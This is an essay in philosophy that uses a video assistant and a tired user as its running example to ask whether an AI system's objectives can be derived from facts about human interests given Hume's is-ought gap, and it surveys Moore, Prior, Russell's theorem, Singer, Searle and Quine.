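# Can an AI's objectives be derived from facts about human interests and needs, given the is-ought gap?

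## What is being asked, and why does it seem impossible?

The is-ought gap is the apparent lack of any valid step from purely factual statements to a statement of what ought to be done. The Scottish philosopher David Hume drew attention to it in 1740. Philosophers now use the name "Hume's law" for the stronger thesis that purely descriptive premises, which only report how things are, never entail a normative conclusion. A normative conclusion is about what someone ought to do or what is good or bad. The gap matters to people who build artificial intelligence because many proposals for what AI systems should pursue start from observed facts about what people choose, what they say they want, what is good for them, or what they need. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) argues that many AI designers move from such facts to an "ought" without noticing.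 If Hume's law holds, the facts alone don't entail the "ought", and the argument needs something more.

The objective of an AI system is whatever its developers build or train it to bring about or conform to. Developers can write a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number, and train the system by trial and error to maximize the total. They can also have the system infer its objective from data about people, an approach called value learning. For chatbots, the data are usually people's judgments of which of two answers is better. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes using these judgments as a decision to substitute preferences for values. Developers can also describe the conduct they want in ordinary prose and train the system to follow that text. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents one such document as a target for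 training and evaluation, and Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) calls another a crucial part of how the company trains its model Claude.

### Ana at one in the morning

Ana says she wants eight hours' sleep, and she needs about that much. But at one every morning she asks her video assistant to play another episode.

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, shown in choices or stated in words. Ana's preferences conflict. She says she prefers sleep to television, but with the remote in her hand she chooses television. An interest is what would make her life go better, and a need is something she must have to avoid serious harm or to live well. Neither depends on what she wants. If Ana came to despise sleep, she would need it just as much. Whether a need should outrank a strong wish is disputed. Suppose the assistant's developers hold every fact about her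 that anyone could collect, including years of viewing logs, sleep-laboratory readings, and her diary. Should the assistant play the episode?

### Hume on inference

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens the third book of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume observes that every system of morality he has met makes the same shift. The writer reasons in the ordinary way for a while, proving the existence of God or making observations about human affairs, then moves from statements using "is" and "is not" to statements that all use "ought" or "ought not". Hume calls the change imperceptible and yet "of the last consequence". He argues that "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who introduces it must explain how it could follow from others "entirely different from it". Hume only asks for an explanation here, and scholars still argue over whether he thought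 anyone could supply it. Logicians have since tried both to prove Hume's law, the claim that no "ought" can be derived from an "is", and to refute it with counterexamples.

The remark comes at the end of a longer argument. Hume had just asked readers to examine a wilful murder "in all lights" and look for the fact they call vice. He says they will find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts until they look inside themselves and find a feeling of disapproval. If we search Ana's living room the same way, we find a tired woman, a request, a program able to grant it and a meeting at nine, but no further fact about what the assistant ought to do.

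Suppose we reason that Ana needs eight hours' sleep, that another episode will take away one of those hours, and that the assistant therefore ought not to play it. The conclusion depends on the word "ought", which appears in neither premise. The argument needs a bridge premise, which is a normative premise that links a fact to an "ought". One example is that the assistant ought never to act against its user's needs. But the facts don't favour that premise over a different one, that the assistant ought to do what its user asks, in which case it ought to play the episode.

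Kim and colleagues consider a catch-all bridge premise, that machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values. They grant that it would make the inference valid, but reject it because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. Developers can filter such conduct out of the training data, but then the machine's norms depend on the principles of whoever did the filtering, and those principles also need to be justified.

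One sort of "ought" seems easy to derive from facts. A hypothetical imperative has the form "if you want E, do M." If Ana wants to be fresh at nine, she should go to bed, and sleep researchers can confirm that going to bed is the means to that end. Hume accepted that reason can guide conduct by informing people that something they would want exists, and by finding the means to what they already want. He counted mistakes of either kind as errors of fact, no more wicked than wrongly thinking a distant fruit would taste good. But a hypothetical imperative applies to whoever has the end, and here that is Ana. Getting from "Ana should go to bed, if she wants to be fresh" to "the assistant should stop" requires the further premise that the assistant ought to serve Ana's ends. Ana also wants to find out who did it, so the argument also needs a view about which of her ends the assistant should serve.

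### Moore on identity

The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued against definitions of "good". In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he considers the proposal that to be good is to be "that which we desire to desire", and admits that it looks plausible. But if A is something that fits this definition, we can still sensibly ask whether it is good to desire to desire A. If the definition were right, this question would mean "Is the desire to desire A one of the things we desire to desire?", and nobody who asks it has anything so complicated in mind. Moore concludes that being good and being what we desire to desire are two different notions, and he thinks the same test defeats any other definition of "good".

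Ana could have been his example. At one in the morning she wishes she wanted sleep more than she does, so sleep is something she desires to desire. We can still ask whether this is a good thing to wish for. She may have picked up the wish from her employer's wellness programme, and the hour after midnight may be the only time in the day she has to herself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) also gives a second form of the test. If "good" meant "pleasant", then "pleasant but not good" would contradict itself, and it does not. Philosophers have never agreed on what either form proves. William Frankena objected in 1939 that Moore assumes what he sets out to show, since someone who defines good as pleasure will deny that the question is really open. A more influential objection, from the 1970s, is that "water" and "H2O" are different concepts, yet experiments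 showed that they refer to the same substance. Goodness might likewise be the same property as pleasure (or, one could add, as the meeting of human needs) even though the words differ in meaning. Moore's defenders reply that the concept of goodness has no gap for such a discovery to fill, whereas the concept of water does, because water is whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers.

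Hume's point is about inference, while Moore's is about whether goodness is identical to some natural property, meaning one that the sciences study. You can accept one point and reject the other. Suppose goodness really is the meeting of needs, as water is H2O. "This meets Ana's needs, therefore it is good" is still not valid by its form alone, and neither is "there is H2O in the glass, therefore there is water in the glass". Each argument needs the identity as an extra premise, and someone has to establish it. Hume and Moore also disagreed about morality itself, since Hume traced vice to a feeling in the observer and Moore thought there were objective truths about goodness. The phrase "naturalistic fallacy" adds to the confusion because Moore used it for the mistake of defining goodness as a natural property, while Kim and colleagues, like many others, use it for the invalid inference from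 "is" to "ought".

### Which facts about Ana?

Someone who dismissed both difficulties would still have to decide which facts to build on. In 2020 the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished six things that developers could align an AI system with, meaning that they could make its conduct match them. These six don't all lead to the same answer in Ana's case.

| Target | The assistant does | At one in the morning |
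|---|---|---|
| Instructions | what she tells it to do | It plays the episode. |
| Expressed intentions | what she means by telling it | It plays one episode and does not run on until dawn. |
| Revealed preferences | what her behaviour shows she prefers | It has the episode ready at five to one. |
| Informed preferences | what she would want if rational and informed | It probably suggests bed, though a well-informed Ana might still choose the episode. |
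| Interests | what is best for her, objectively speaking | It works toward lights out by whatever means are most effective. |
| Values | what it morally ought to do, as a person or society defines that | Respect for an adult's choices favours the episode; concern for her health favours at least a word of warning. |

More data about Ana would make several of these entries more precise, but it wouldn't show which row to use. Developers also don't have to pick a single row. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which Anthropic uses in training, lists a user's immediate desires, final goals, autonomy and wellbeing as separate considerations and leaves the model to judge how to balance them. This approach is also a normative position that somebody had to adopt.

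### Three steps

Going from data about Ana to an objective for her assistant involves three steps, which need different kinds of support.

When we infer what she wants from her behaviour, we infer one fact from others, as a doctor infers an illness from symptoms, and we can be wrong in the same way. She may ask for the episode because she loves the series, because the button is under her thumb, or because she dreads the morning. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) makes this point about people who rank answers for training. The same ranking could express a deep ethical commitment, a whim, conformity, a misunderstanding, or an attempt to steer the AI's future outputs. He then argues that no amount of further behavioural data could resolve the ambiguity, because what someone chose and what they ought to choose are logically distinct. This argument conflates two questions. Which motive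 was at work is a question of psychology, perhaps a very hard one, and even a perfect answer to it would not settle what the person ought to have chosen.

Moore's question comes up in the step from what Ana wants to what is good for her. Doctors can describe what sleeping five hours a night does to a person. But saying that her life would go better with more sleep and fewer episodes is a judgment about what makes a life go well, and philosophers disagree about whether such judgments are entirely factual. The step is short for those who think a good life consists in getting what one wants, though even they must decide which of Ana's conflicting wants to count.

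Moving from what Ana wants, or what is good for her, to what the assistant ought to do changes the subject from Ana to a machine. Even if she would be better off asleep, and the surest way for the assistant to get her to sleep is to pretend the connection has failed, it does not follow that it ought to lie to her. Moore at first tried to connect the good and the ought by defining "one ought to do x" as "x will produce the most good possible." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell applied Moore's own test to this definition. He objected that it would make "one ought to do what will produce the most good" mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good, and Moore gave the definition up.

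OpenAI, for example, aims to benefit humanity but does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow instructions according to an order of authority, even when some people would dislike the result. This policy may be mistaken, but it is not contradictory, as it would be if what an AI ought to do followed directly from what is good for people.

### Knowing and doing

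Even if someone makes all three steps soundly and a machine contains the result, the machine may not act on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) considers the hopeful view that it would, called natural alignment. If moral truths are objective, an AI might discover them as it might prove a theorem, reach the same conclusions as a human or an extraterrestrial, and adopt them without being forced. The comparison with mathematics supports the claim that an AI would discover moral truths better than the claim that it would adopt them. Hume held that to know virtue is one thing, and it is "another to conform the will to it". Anyone who holds that moral truths bind every rational mind must therefore also show that these truths would motivate every well-disposed mind, and Hume thought nobody could prove that in advance of experience.

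Developers face this as a training problem. OpenAI says its models do not fully match its written target because training lags behind changes to the target, sometimes accidentally teaches the opposite of what it says, and cannot cover every situation. A model can also produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Askell and Carlsmith likewise warn that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect their document.

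These are facts about causes, and they don't change whether an objective is justified. Suppose Ana's developers conclude, for good reasons, that the assistant ought to suggest bed at one, but they train it on records from a service that counted hours watched, and it plays the episode instead. The training has failed, but the reasons for suggesting bed are as good as before. Conversely, an assistant may reliably shut down at one every night even though it ought not to.

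Following Hume, R. M. Hare and others tied motivation more closely to moral judgment, holding that sincerely accepting "x is good" requires at least some motivation to pursue x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Moore's own argument does not rely on this idea. On Hare's view, a system that can state what it ought to do but has no tendency to do it has not accepted the judgment. But a system could accept an "ought" in this sense, and act on it faithfully, even if nobody has good reason to endorse it.

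## Does logic forbid getting an ought from an is?

An argument is valid when its conclusion holds in every possible case in which its premises hold. Prior (1960), in *The autonomy of ethics*, offered several valid arguments that seem to break Hume's law. Arthur Prior was a logician from New Zealand, and the two best-known arguments, which work as a pair, concern his countrymen:

- The English commonly drink tea. Therefore, either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
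- The English do not commonly drink tea. But either they do or every New Zealander ought to be shot. Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid. An either-or sentence is true as long as one half is true, so the fact about tea is enough to establish it. And if an either-or sentence is true but one half is false, the other half must be true. Hume's law fails whether or not the either-or sentence is itself normative. If it is, the argument that introduces it goes from a fact about tea to a normative conclusion. If it isn't, the argument that uses it as a premise goes from two non-normative premises to the conclusion that every New Zealander ought to be shot.

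Nobody could use the pair to establish that anyone ought to be shot. J. M. Shorter called the procedure futile in 1961, and Humberstone, in *A Farewell to Fragility* (2024), gives a reason: the two arguments can't both have true premises, since one assumes that the English drink tea and the other that they don't. In 1988 the philosopher Toomas Karmo built a version of Hume's law on this observation, in which the either-or sentence is non-ethical if the English drink tea and ethical if they don't. The logician Gillian Russell objects that whether a sentence is normative should depend on its content, not on whether the English drink tea. But Hume's law is supposed to cover all valid arguments, useful or not, so anyone who agrees with her needs another way to restate it.

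### Idle words

Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, treated Hume's law as one case of the general fact that a valid argument's conclusion contains nothing of substance that was missing from its premises. For the same reason, you can't derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention hedgehogs. The moral half of Prior's either-or sentence makes no difference to whether the argument is valid. We can replace "every New Zealander ought to be shot" with "every New Zealander is a hedgehog", and the fact about tea still entails the result. Pigden proved that if a moral word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it can always be replaced in this way without making the argument invalid.

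Pigden's proof applies only to words that are not part of logic. Deontic logic treats "ought" as a logical word, like "not" or "necessarily", and has its own rules, for example that whatever ought to happen is permissible, so Pigden had to deny that deontic logic is really logic.

In a 1997 book, Gerhard Schurz proved that, in a large family of deontic logics, if purely descriptive premises entail a conclusion containing "ought", we can replace whatever stands under the "ought" with anything else and the argument remains valid. For example, "the English drink tea" entails "either the English drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be pampered", and the entailment holds whatever we put in place of "be pampered". To state this result, Schurz must first decide which words are normative. Defenders and critics of Hume's law often disagree about exactly that, and they may well disagree about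 "need".

### Russell's theorem

In *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), Russell defines normative sentences by how changing the moral standard affects their truth, regardless of the words they contain, so she doesn't need the list. Her 2023 book *Barriers to Entailment* develops this approach at length.

She uses models, which are simplified pictures of reality. Each model has four parts: a set W of possible worlds, a non-empty set S of worlds within W that count as ideal, one world that counts as actual, and an assignment of "true" or "false" to every basic sentence at every world. "It ought to be that p", written Op, is true when p is true at every ideal world. "It is permissible that p" is true when p is true at some ideal world, and "it is necessary that p" is true when p is true at every world in W.

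Now take a model and change only which worlds count as ideal. Russell calls the result an S-shift. Everything that happens at any world stays as it was. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and false in some S-shift of that model, and otherwise it is descriptive. "The English commonly drink tea" is descriptive, because redrawing the set of ideal worlds cannot affect how much tea anyone drinks. "Every New Zealander ought to be shot" is normative. "Either you ought to sit or it is not the case that you ought to sit" contains the word "ought" twice but is true in every model, so it counts as descriptive. Her theorem is as follows:

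A descriptive set of premises does not entail a normative conclusion unless the conclusion is true in every S-shift of every model in which the premises are true.

To prove this, suppose the "unless" condition is not met. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and an S-shift of it in which the conclusion is false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the argument is invalid.

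On Russell's definition, Prior's either-or sentence is normative because, if the English don't drink tea, its truth depends on which worlds are ideal. The argument that uses it as a premise therefore has a normative set of premises, and the theorem doesn't apply. The argument that introduces it goes from a descriptive premise to a normative conclusion, but it meets the "unless" condition because, if the English drink tea, the sentence is true whichever worlds are ideal.

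### Why "unless"?

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can". George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this principle threatens Hume's law. The principle implies that if someone can't do something, it is not the case that they ought to do it. Suppose Ana's video assistant can't dim her bedroom lights. Then it is not the case that the assistant ought to dim them. This conclusion about what the assistant ought to do follows from a fact about engineering.

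Someone who wants a law without exceptions could deny that this argument is valid, as Pigden does when he limits logic to a core that leaves out words like "ought" and "can". Or they could deny that a sentence beginning "it is not the case that she ought" is normative. But Russell shows that closely related principles lead to conclusions with no "not" in them, such as that whatever is bound to happen is permissible. She prefers to admit the exception and explain it. In her models, every ideal world is a possible world, so if there is no possible world where the assistant dims the lights, there is no such ideal world either, however the set of ideal worlds is redrawn.

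The same exception appears in a case that nobody finds troubling. The philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods, one on the tallest mountain and one on the coldest, who know every truth expressible without words like "I" and "here". Neither can deduce "I live on the tallest mountain", because the sentence is true for one god and false for the other. But if all gods live on mountains, each can deduce "If I am a god, I live on a mountain", because that is true whoever says it. Russell proves one general theorem that covers this case, Hume's law, and three other limits: on deriving general claims from particular ones, claims about the future from claims about the past, and claims about what must be from claims about what is. All five limits have the same "unless" clause, though each involves a different kind of shift.

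Critics have suspected that the clause makes the theorem trivial, reducing it to the claim that facts never entail an "ought" unless they do. In a passage of her book that Humberstone quotes, Russell replies that the clause sets a stronger condition, since the conclusion must also be true in all the shifted models. This reply doesn't quite work, because descriptive premises stay true under every shift, and so does any conclusion they entail. An argument from descriptive premises therefore meets the clause exactly when it is valid.

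So we can't use the theorem to detect bad arguments. To show that a particular argument fails, we still have to find a shift that leaves its premises true and makes its conclusion false. But the theorem does establish that any "ought" that follows from descriptive premises would follow whatever the ideal worlds were, so it can't help anyone choose between moral standards. For example, the fact that the assistant can't dim the lights removes an option, but it has no bearing on whether the assistant should play the episode or suggest bed.

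### Objections to the proof

Russell first devised the "unless" clause for sentences containing words like "I" and "here", and later applied it to Hume's law. An earlier version of the law, in Restall and Russell's *Barriers to Consequence* (2010), lacked the clause and was meant to have no exceptions. It counted a sentence as normative only if every model in which the sentence is true has a variant in which it is false, where a variant could change which worlds are ideal or add new ones. Vranas raised two problems in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"* (2010), which discusses the same paper under its other title. One, a technical problem, is that if p is true at every possible world, it is true at every ideal one, so "p is necessary" entails "p ought to be", and the law is false for any language that can express necessity. Russell suggested to him in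 conversation that some morally satisfactory worlds might not be possible worlds, but Vranas found this implausible.

Vranas considered his other problem more serious. "Every citizen ought to vote" is clearly a moral sentence, but it isn't normative on the 2010 definition, because in a model with no citizens it is true whichever worlds count as ideal. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" has the same problem. The 2010 law therefore didn't settle whether facts could entail such sentences. Bridge premises, such as "If a user needs something, the assistant ought to protect it", have the same form, so the law left open whether they could themselves be derived from facts.

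Russell accepted the criticism. Her later definition requires only one model in which a shift makes the sentence false, so "Every citizen ought to vote" now counts as normative, and the argument from necessity falls under the "unless" clause. Neither of Vranas's objections applies to the 2022 theorem.

Humberstone objects that the proof never uses the assumption that the conclusion is normative, so the theorem includes a condition it doesn't need. Russell has a fair defence of the wording, which compares the theorem to advice about trains in Melbourne. Every train from the suburb of Burnley goes to the city, so you warn visitors about picking the right train only for the trip back. Likewise, a shift can't make a true descriptive conclusion false, so only normative conclusions need the warning.

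Humberstone also objects that Russell classifies the premises as a set, while Prior's challenge was about classifying sentences one at a time. Even so, the theorem still covers every argument with purely descriptive premises, because if no single premise can go from true to false under a shift, the whole set can't either. But Humberstone is right that Prior's result stands. No division of sentences into two classes gives a law without exceptions, and Russell's theorem allows for exceptions through its "unless" clause.

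His most damaging point is that the "unless" clause can excuse even clear counterexamples. It is absurd to claim that no statement about what exists follows from a statement about everything, since "everything is physical" entails "something is physical". Yet Russell's general theorem, with a suitable kind of shift, gives a version of this claim too, and the "unless" clause excuses the counterexample. So having a proof of this form is weak evidence that Hume's law was a good idea. The case for the law depends on what kind of "ought" conclusions the clause allows to follow from facts.

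### Norms that make a difference

In *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, Singer (2015) builds his version of the law around that point. He represents the content of a sentence as a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world and a norm, where a norm is a plan for what to do in every situation. The content of "snow is white" includes every pair whose world has white snow, whatever the norm. Singer counts a sentence as non-normative if, whenever its content includes a world paired with one norm, it includes that world paired with every norm.

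He then calls a conclusion relevantly normative if it rules out some norm in the worlds where the premises are true. His law is that non-normative premises that can all be true together never entail a relevantly normative conclusion. This follows because the conclusion of a valid argument includes every world-norm pair that all the premises include. If the premises are non-normative, they include every norm paired with each world where they are all true. The conclusion must include those pairs too, so it rules out no norm in those worlds.

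This version explains why nobody would offer Prior's argument seriously. Suppose two people agree that the English drink tea but disagree about whether New Zealanders ought to be shot. Telling them that either the English drink tea or New Zealanders ought to be shot will not bring them closer to agreement. This version also deals with Gideon Rosen's trick. Let "flurg" mean doing whatever one ought not to do in front of children. From "Lauren is in front of children" we can deduce "Lauren ought not to flurg", a simple "ought" from a simple fact. But flurging is by definition whatever the correct norm forbids in front of children. The conclusion is therefore true on every norm, and Lauren can't learn from it what to avoid.

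Singer considers Rachel, who is undecided about whether she ought to donate to charity. Her beliefs allow for one combination of facts and norms on which she ought to donate, and another on which she need not. He shows that no valid argument from non-normative premises can settle the question for her if she already accepts the premises. New facts can settle it, but only through norms she already holds. For example, Rachel might believe that she ought to donate if the charity saves lives. Learning that it does would then settle the question, because her conditional belief serves as a bridge premise.

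Singer's version is clear, but we can't use it to list the sentences that facts never entail, because whether a conclusion is relevantly normative depends on the premises. Singer avoids the exceptions that Russell admits, but gives up Russell's fixed classes of sentences. Prior's dilemma makes it impossible to have fixed classes without exceptions.

### Searle on promising

John Searle's *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"* (1964) presents a derivation with no irrelevant clauses. He starts with the fact that Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." He infers that Jones promised to pay, then that Jones placed himself under an obligation to pay, then that he is under that obligation, and finally that he ought to pay. To support some of these steps, Searle adds premises that he regards as factual or true by definition. These are that Jones spoke in normal circumstances and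 was not acting in a play, that promising is by definition taking on an obligation, and that nothing has since released Jones from his.

The standard answer, which R. M. Hare gave in the same year, is that the derivation relies on a hidden normative premise that people ought to keep their promises. The premise is easy to miss because "under an obligation" can be read in two ways. A historian can correctly report that, under the code of honour, an insulted gentleman of 1800 was under an obligation to fight a duel, but it doesn't follow that he ought to have fought. If "Jones is under an obligation" likewise reports the rules of promising, it states a fact, but "Jones ought to pay" doesn't follow until we add that people ought to follow those rules. If it instead means that Jones really ought to pay, it doesn't follow from what he said to Smith without the same premise.

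Searle would reply that nobody can understand promising without seeing that it binds, so the supposed moral premise is only part of the meaning of the word. Russell's theorem can't settle this dispute, because a supporter of Searle could exclude every model in which someone has promised to pay and does not pay at some ideal world. Within the remaining models the derivation is valid, and it meets the "unless" condition. But excluding the other models is a way of accepting that people ought to keep promises.

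The theorem covers only what follows by logic, but the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried" also depends on what "bachelor" means. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* observes that a barrier for logic alone doesn't rule out bridge principles that are true by meaning. Ruling those out requires a separate argument that moral words have no definition in natural terms, which Moore tried to provide.

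### The argument about Ana

We can now apply the test to the argument "Ana needs sleep, so the assistant ought to protect her sleep". Let n stand for "Ana needs sleep" and p for "the assistant protects Ana's sleep". The premise is n and the conclusion is Op.

Our model has two worlds, and Ana needs sleep in both. In the actual world the assistant plays another episode at one in the morning, and in the other world it stops. We can change which world is ideal without changing anything else.

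| Ideal world | n: Ana needs sleep | Op: the assistant ought to protect her sleep | If n, then Op |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one where it stops | true | true | true |
| The one where it plays on | true | false | false |

In the lower row the premise is true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. It would still be invalid if we added every record of Ana's habits and health, and a survey in which everyone on Earth says that the assistant ought to stop. These premises describe what happens or what people think in the actual world, so they stay true there whichever world is ideal.

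If we add the bridge premise "if Ana needs sleep, the assistant ought to protect her sleep", the argument becomes valid by modus ponens. The table also shows that this premise is normative, since it goes from true to false when the ideal world changes. The premises are therefore no longer all descriptive, so the argument doesn't violate Hume's law.

This valid argument has the same form as Prior's argument for shooting New Zealanders, because its bridge premise, "If Ana needs sleep, the assistant ought to protect her sleep", is equivalent to "Either Ana does not need sleep or the assistant ought to protect her sleep". The bridge premise would follow, as in Prior's other argument, from the plain fact that Ana does not need sleep, if that were a fact. But then nobody could use the premise to conclude that the assistant ought to protect her sleep, because that requires that she does need sleep.

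A normative premise can also be harder to spot. Suppose someone argues that everything Ana's doctor says is true, that her doctor says the assistant ought to protect her sleep, and that the assistant therefore ought to do so. (Karmo credits a student with the original example, about a man called Alfie.) The argument is valid, and neither premise looks like a moral claim. But in the model where playing on is ideal, the doctor's claim about the assistant is false, so the premise that everything the doctor says is true is false too. That premise is normative, because accepting someone's word on what ought to happen means taking a position on what ought to happen.

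### Facts, dependence and evidence

Pigden (2025), in his review of *Barriers to Entailment*, argues that Russell's proof gives no support to the view that values are not facts, though people often take Hume's law to show this. We can't derive substantive claims about the future from claims about the past for essentially the same reason that we can't derive an ought from an is, yet nobody concludes from this that claims about the future are neither true nor false. It may be a fact that the assistant ought to stop the episode. The theorem shows only that this does not follow logically from the facts about Ana's sleep.

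Hume's law is also compatible with the idea that moral facts depend on natural ones. Many philosophers hold that two situations can't differ morally unless they also differ in some natural respect. If so, it may be necessarily true that whenever a person is as tired as Ana and their assistant is in the same position as hers, the assistant ought to stop. Pigden points out that such a conditional, if true, would still not be a truth of logic. The link between water and H2O is not a truth of logic either. When Russell changes which worlds count as ideal while keeping the facts fixed, she is testing the form of an argument, so she doesn't have to suppose that morality could really vary while everything else stayed the same.

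Russell's proof and Singer's also cover only deductive arguments. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a rash has good evidence, although these symptoms don't entail an infection. Singer doubts that any general law could cover all non-deductive reasoning, since someone could always invent a logic in which "snow is white" supports "Rachel ought to donate to charity". He thinks a similar gap may exist for particular methods, such as generalising from observed cases, but each method would need its own investigation. So a person can hold that Ana's exhaustion strongly supports, but doesn't entail, the conclusion that the assistant ought to stop. A critic may answer that exhaustion supports this only for someone who already thinks exhaustion is bad and that assistants should care about it. That may well be right, but defending it would require an argument about what counts as a reason,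 which the theorem doesn't provide.

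## How did Quine fit norms into natural science?

Epistemology is the philosophical study of knowledge, including what counts as a good reason for a belief. Epistemologists face their own version of the is-ought gap. Psychologists can describe how people come to trust a horoscope, but the description doesn't seem to settle whether people ought to trust it. The American philosopher W. V. Quine was a naturalist, meaning he saw everything, including norms, as part of the world that science studies. He therefore had to rely only on what scientists can find out to explain how people ought to form beliefs.

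### Settling for psychology

Quine (1969), in *Epistemology Naturalized*, starts from an older project that he thinks has failed. Its followers wanted to give science a secure basis in sense experience by translating statements about physical things into statements about experience, and by proving the truths of science from what people had observed. Hume had already seen that the proofs were impossible, because even a modest generalisation covers more cases than anyone has observed. Rudolf Carnap came nearest to the translation in 1928, but Quine argues that it can't be done either, because a single statement about the world usually implies nothing about experience on its own. Scientists derive predictions from many statements together, so when a prediction fails, they learn that at least one of the statements is false but not which one.

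Quine suggests that we "settle for psychology" when we study knowledge. A person's senses receive a "meager input" of light, sound and pressure, and in time the person produces a "torrential output", a description of a three-dimensional world with a history. Psychologists can study how people get from one to the other as they would any other natural process. Earlier philosophers would have called this circular, since psychology belongs to the science they were trying to justify. Quine replies that the circularity is harmless once we stop trying to deduce science from observations and only want to understand how the two are linked. He compares the epistemologist to a sailor who has to rebuild his boat while staying afloat in it.

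### Kim's objection

Jaegwon Kim (not the Kim who wrote about AI designers with Donaldson and Hooker) objected in *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (1988) that this changes the subject. Since Descartes, epistemologists have asked which beliefs we are justified in holding, whereas Quine's psychologist asks what causes us to hold them. Kim argues that they study different relations between evidence and theory. How the senses produce beliefs varies from species to species, but how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis does not depend on whose brain is processing it. Kim says Quine's project may be good science but isn't epistemology, because an inquiry that drops justification also drops knowledge.

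Kim adds that psychologists can't identify beliefs without using norms. To work out what someone believes, we have to interpret what they say and do, which requires assuming that their beliefs are largely coherent and rational. Psychologists could study brain states instead, but they would have to either match these to beliefs, which raises the same problem, or stop studying beliefs. This part of Kim's case is weaker, because a psychologist could use standards of rationality as a tool for interpreting people without holding that anyone ought to meet them.

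Kim wants criteria of justified belief stated in purely descriptive terms, and he thinks two beliefs can't differ in justification without some natural difference between them. He objects that Quine stopped asking which natural facts make a belief justified.

Hilary Putnam read Quine the same way. According to *How to Read "Epistemology Naturalized"*, Quine repeatedly assured Putnam that he did not mean to "rule out the normative", but Putnam could find no other way to read the 1969 paper.

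### Norms as engineering

Quine had answered this kind of criticism in 1986, two years before Kim's paper, in a reply to the philosopher Morton White. Wrenn (2006) quotes the passage and examines it at length in *Epistemology as Engineering?*. Quine wrote that normative epistemology is a branch of engineering, the technology of seeking truth or, more cautiously, of making predictions. It uses mathematics to expose the gambler's fallacy (the belief that a run of reds makes black more likely), psychology to expose wishful thinking, and physics and neurology to discount reports of the occult. Its advice concerns what works for a given end and, unlike morality as Quine saw it, raises no question of ultimate value. He wrote that the normative "becomes descriptive when the terminal parameter is expressed", meaning when the end is stated.

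The terminal parameter is the end that the advice serves. Suppose researchers want to know whether a ban on screens after midnight helps people sleep, and a colleague tells them to decide by lot who gets the ban. We can restate this rule as Quine suggests:

1. The norm is "You ought to assign people to the ban by lot."
2. The end is to predict how much longer people will sleep if they follow the ban.
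3. With the end stated, the norm becomes "Studies that assign people by lot predict the effect of the ban more accurately than studies that let people choose."

The last sentence contains no "ought", and researchers can test it. Suppose they first let people choose, and those who choose the ban sleep an hour longer than the others. Much of the difference could arise because people who already go to bed early are happy to give up late-night screens. When the researchers assign people by lot, the difference is only twenty minutes. They then try the ban on a new group, who sleep about twenty minutes longer than before. If studies of other treatments keep turning out this way, the rule is well supported. If they stop, researchers have grounds to revise the rule, as with any other scientific claim.

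Wrenn gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to find which parts of the brain are active during a task. But fMRI tracks blood flow, while the brain processes information with electrical signals, so it wasn't clear how far to trust the results. In 2001 Nikos Logothetis and colleagues reported measuring both at once. Blood flow matched the signals arriving in an area and the processing within it, but not the signals the area sent out. Researchers learned from this finding about brains how they ought to use fMRI. It is a good way to find areas that are receiving or processing signals and a poor way to find areas that are sending them.

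Quine treated empiricism the same way. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990) he pointed out that, according to science, information about the world reaches us only through our senses, and he took this as a warning against telepaths and soothsayers. Chen (2025), in *Quine's naturalism*, collects other norms from his work, such as preferring simple hypotheses and disturbing existing beliefs as little as possible. When these norms conflict, scientists have to balance them case by case. Carlson, in *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized*, argues that clarifying concepts is also part of the engineering, since Quine regarded scientific theory as a tool for prediction and thought that clearer concepts improve it.

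This answers part of Kim's objection, because Quine can criticise a way of forming beliefs as well as describe it. He can say that people who consult astrologers predict badly, even if their brains are working normally.

### Is it the naturalistic fallacy?

Nuhlíček (2023), in *Quine a naturalistický omyl* ("Quine and the Naturalistic Fallacy"), asks whether Quine derives an "ought" from an "is". One of the two defences he considers comes from B. Trybulec, who accepts that naturalists derive norms from facts but thinks this is a mistake only if norms have some source independent of experience, which naturalists deny. But even if naturalists have no other way to get norms, that doesn't make the inference valid.

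Nuhlíček prefers the other defence, that Quine's norms are advice about means. For example, he says that if our goal is a safe, working bridge, the statement that a certain steel pillar won't carry rail traffic has the normative consequence that we shouldn't use the pillar. He concludes that Quine, read this way, probably does not commit the fallacy.

Nuhlíček, however, has Quine say that the descriptive becomes normative when the end is stated, whereas Quine wrote that the normative becomes descriptive. On Quine's version, "we shouldn't use that pillar" means that a bridge built with it would not safely carry trains. That claim is descriptive by Russell's test, since it stays true whichever worlds count as ideal. Quine's version therefore doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because the "ought" is shorthand for a descriptive claim.

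In Nuhlíček's version, the goal turns a fact about steel into a recommendation. But it is also a fact that the town council wants a railway bridge, so the argument still needs a normative premise, such as that the engineers ought to build what the council wants. Quine therefore avoids the fallacy, but only by giving advice that leaves open whether anyone should pursue the end.

### Which objections does the reply answer?

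Wrenn separates seven versions of the complaint that a scientific epistemology can't be normative enough. He concludes that the comparison with engineering fully answers only four of them.

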